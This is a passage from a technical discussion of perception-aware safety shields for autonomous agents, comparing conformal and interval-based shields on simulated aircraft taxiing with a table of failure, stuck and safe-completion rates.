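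If an agent using this shield starts in a safe set and always has a permitted action, it is guaranteed to stay safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the lowest probability that an action permitted by the perfect-perception shield keeps the agent in the safe set. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence in the labelled data and for any policy, so it can also cover an agent that is still learning. But the bound falls quickly as H grows. Even with γ = 1, as in the experiments, and β = 0.95, the highest value tested, it is only 0.36 for 20 steps.

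Scarbro and Mangal compared the two methods in simulated taxiing, with 200 runs of 20 steps each at every setting. They used the perception data from the conformal shield's own experiment. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures. In the adversarial case, they searched the permitted ranges for the error rates that cause the most failures.

| Shield | Perception errors | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
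|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | random within the ranges | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval-based | random within the ranges | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Conformal | adversarial | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Interval-based | adversarial | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The conformal shield avoided failures mostly by stopping the agent. At the setting with the most safe finishes, it completed about 25 percent of runs, and most of the other runs failed. A simpler shield that tracked a single belief based on average error rates completed about 40 percent, but it has no proven guarantee.

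On taxiing data from earlier work, the shield of Carr and colleagues allowed almost no actions from the first step, because it treats very rare misreadings the same as common ones. The interval-based shield did better there, with 25.5 percent of runs failing and 21.5 percent getting stuck. However, it was too slow for the two larger test problems, which have 82 and 344 states.

The rates for each state may also depend on the policy. A state in the taxiing model covers a range of positions, and a policy that keeps the plane at the outer end of that range will produce different images from those in the labelled data. The network may misread those images more often, even though the plane is in the same model state.
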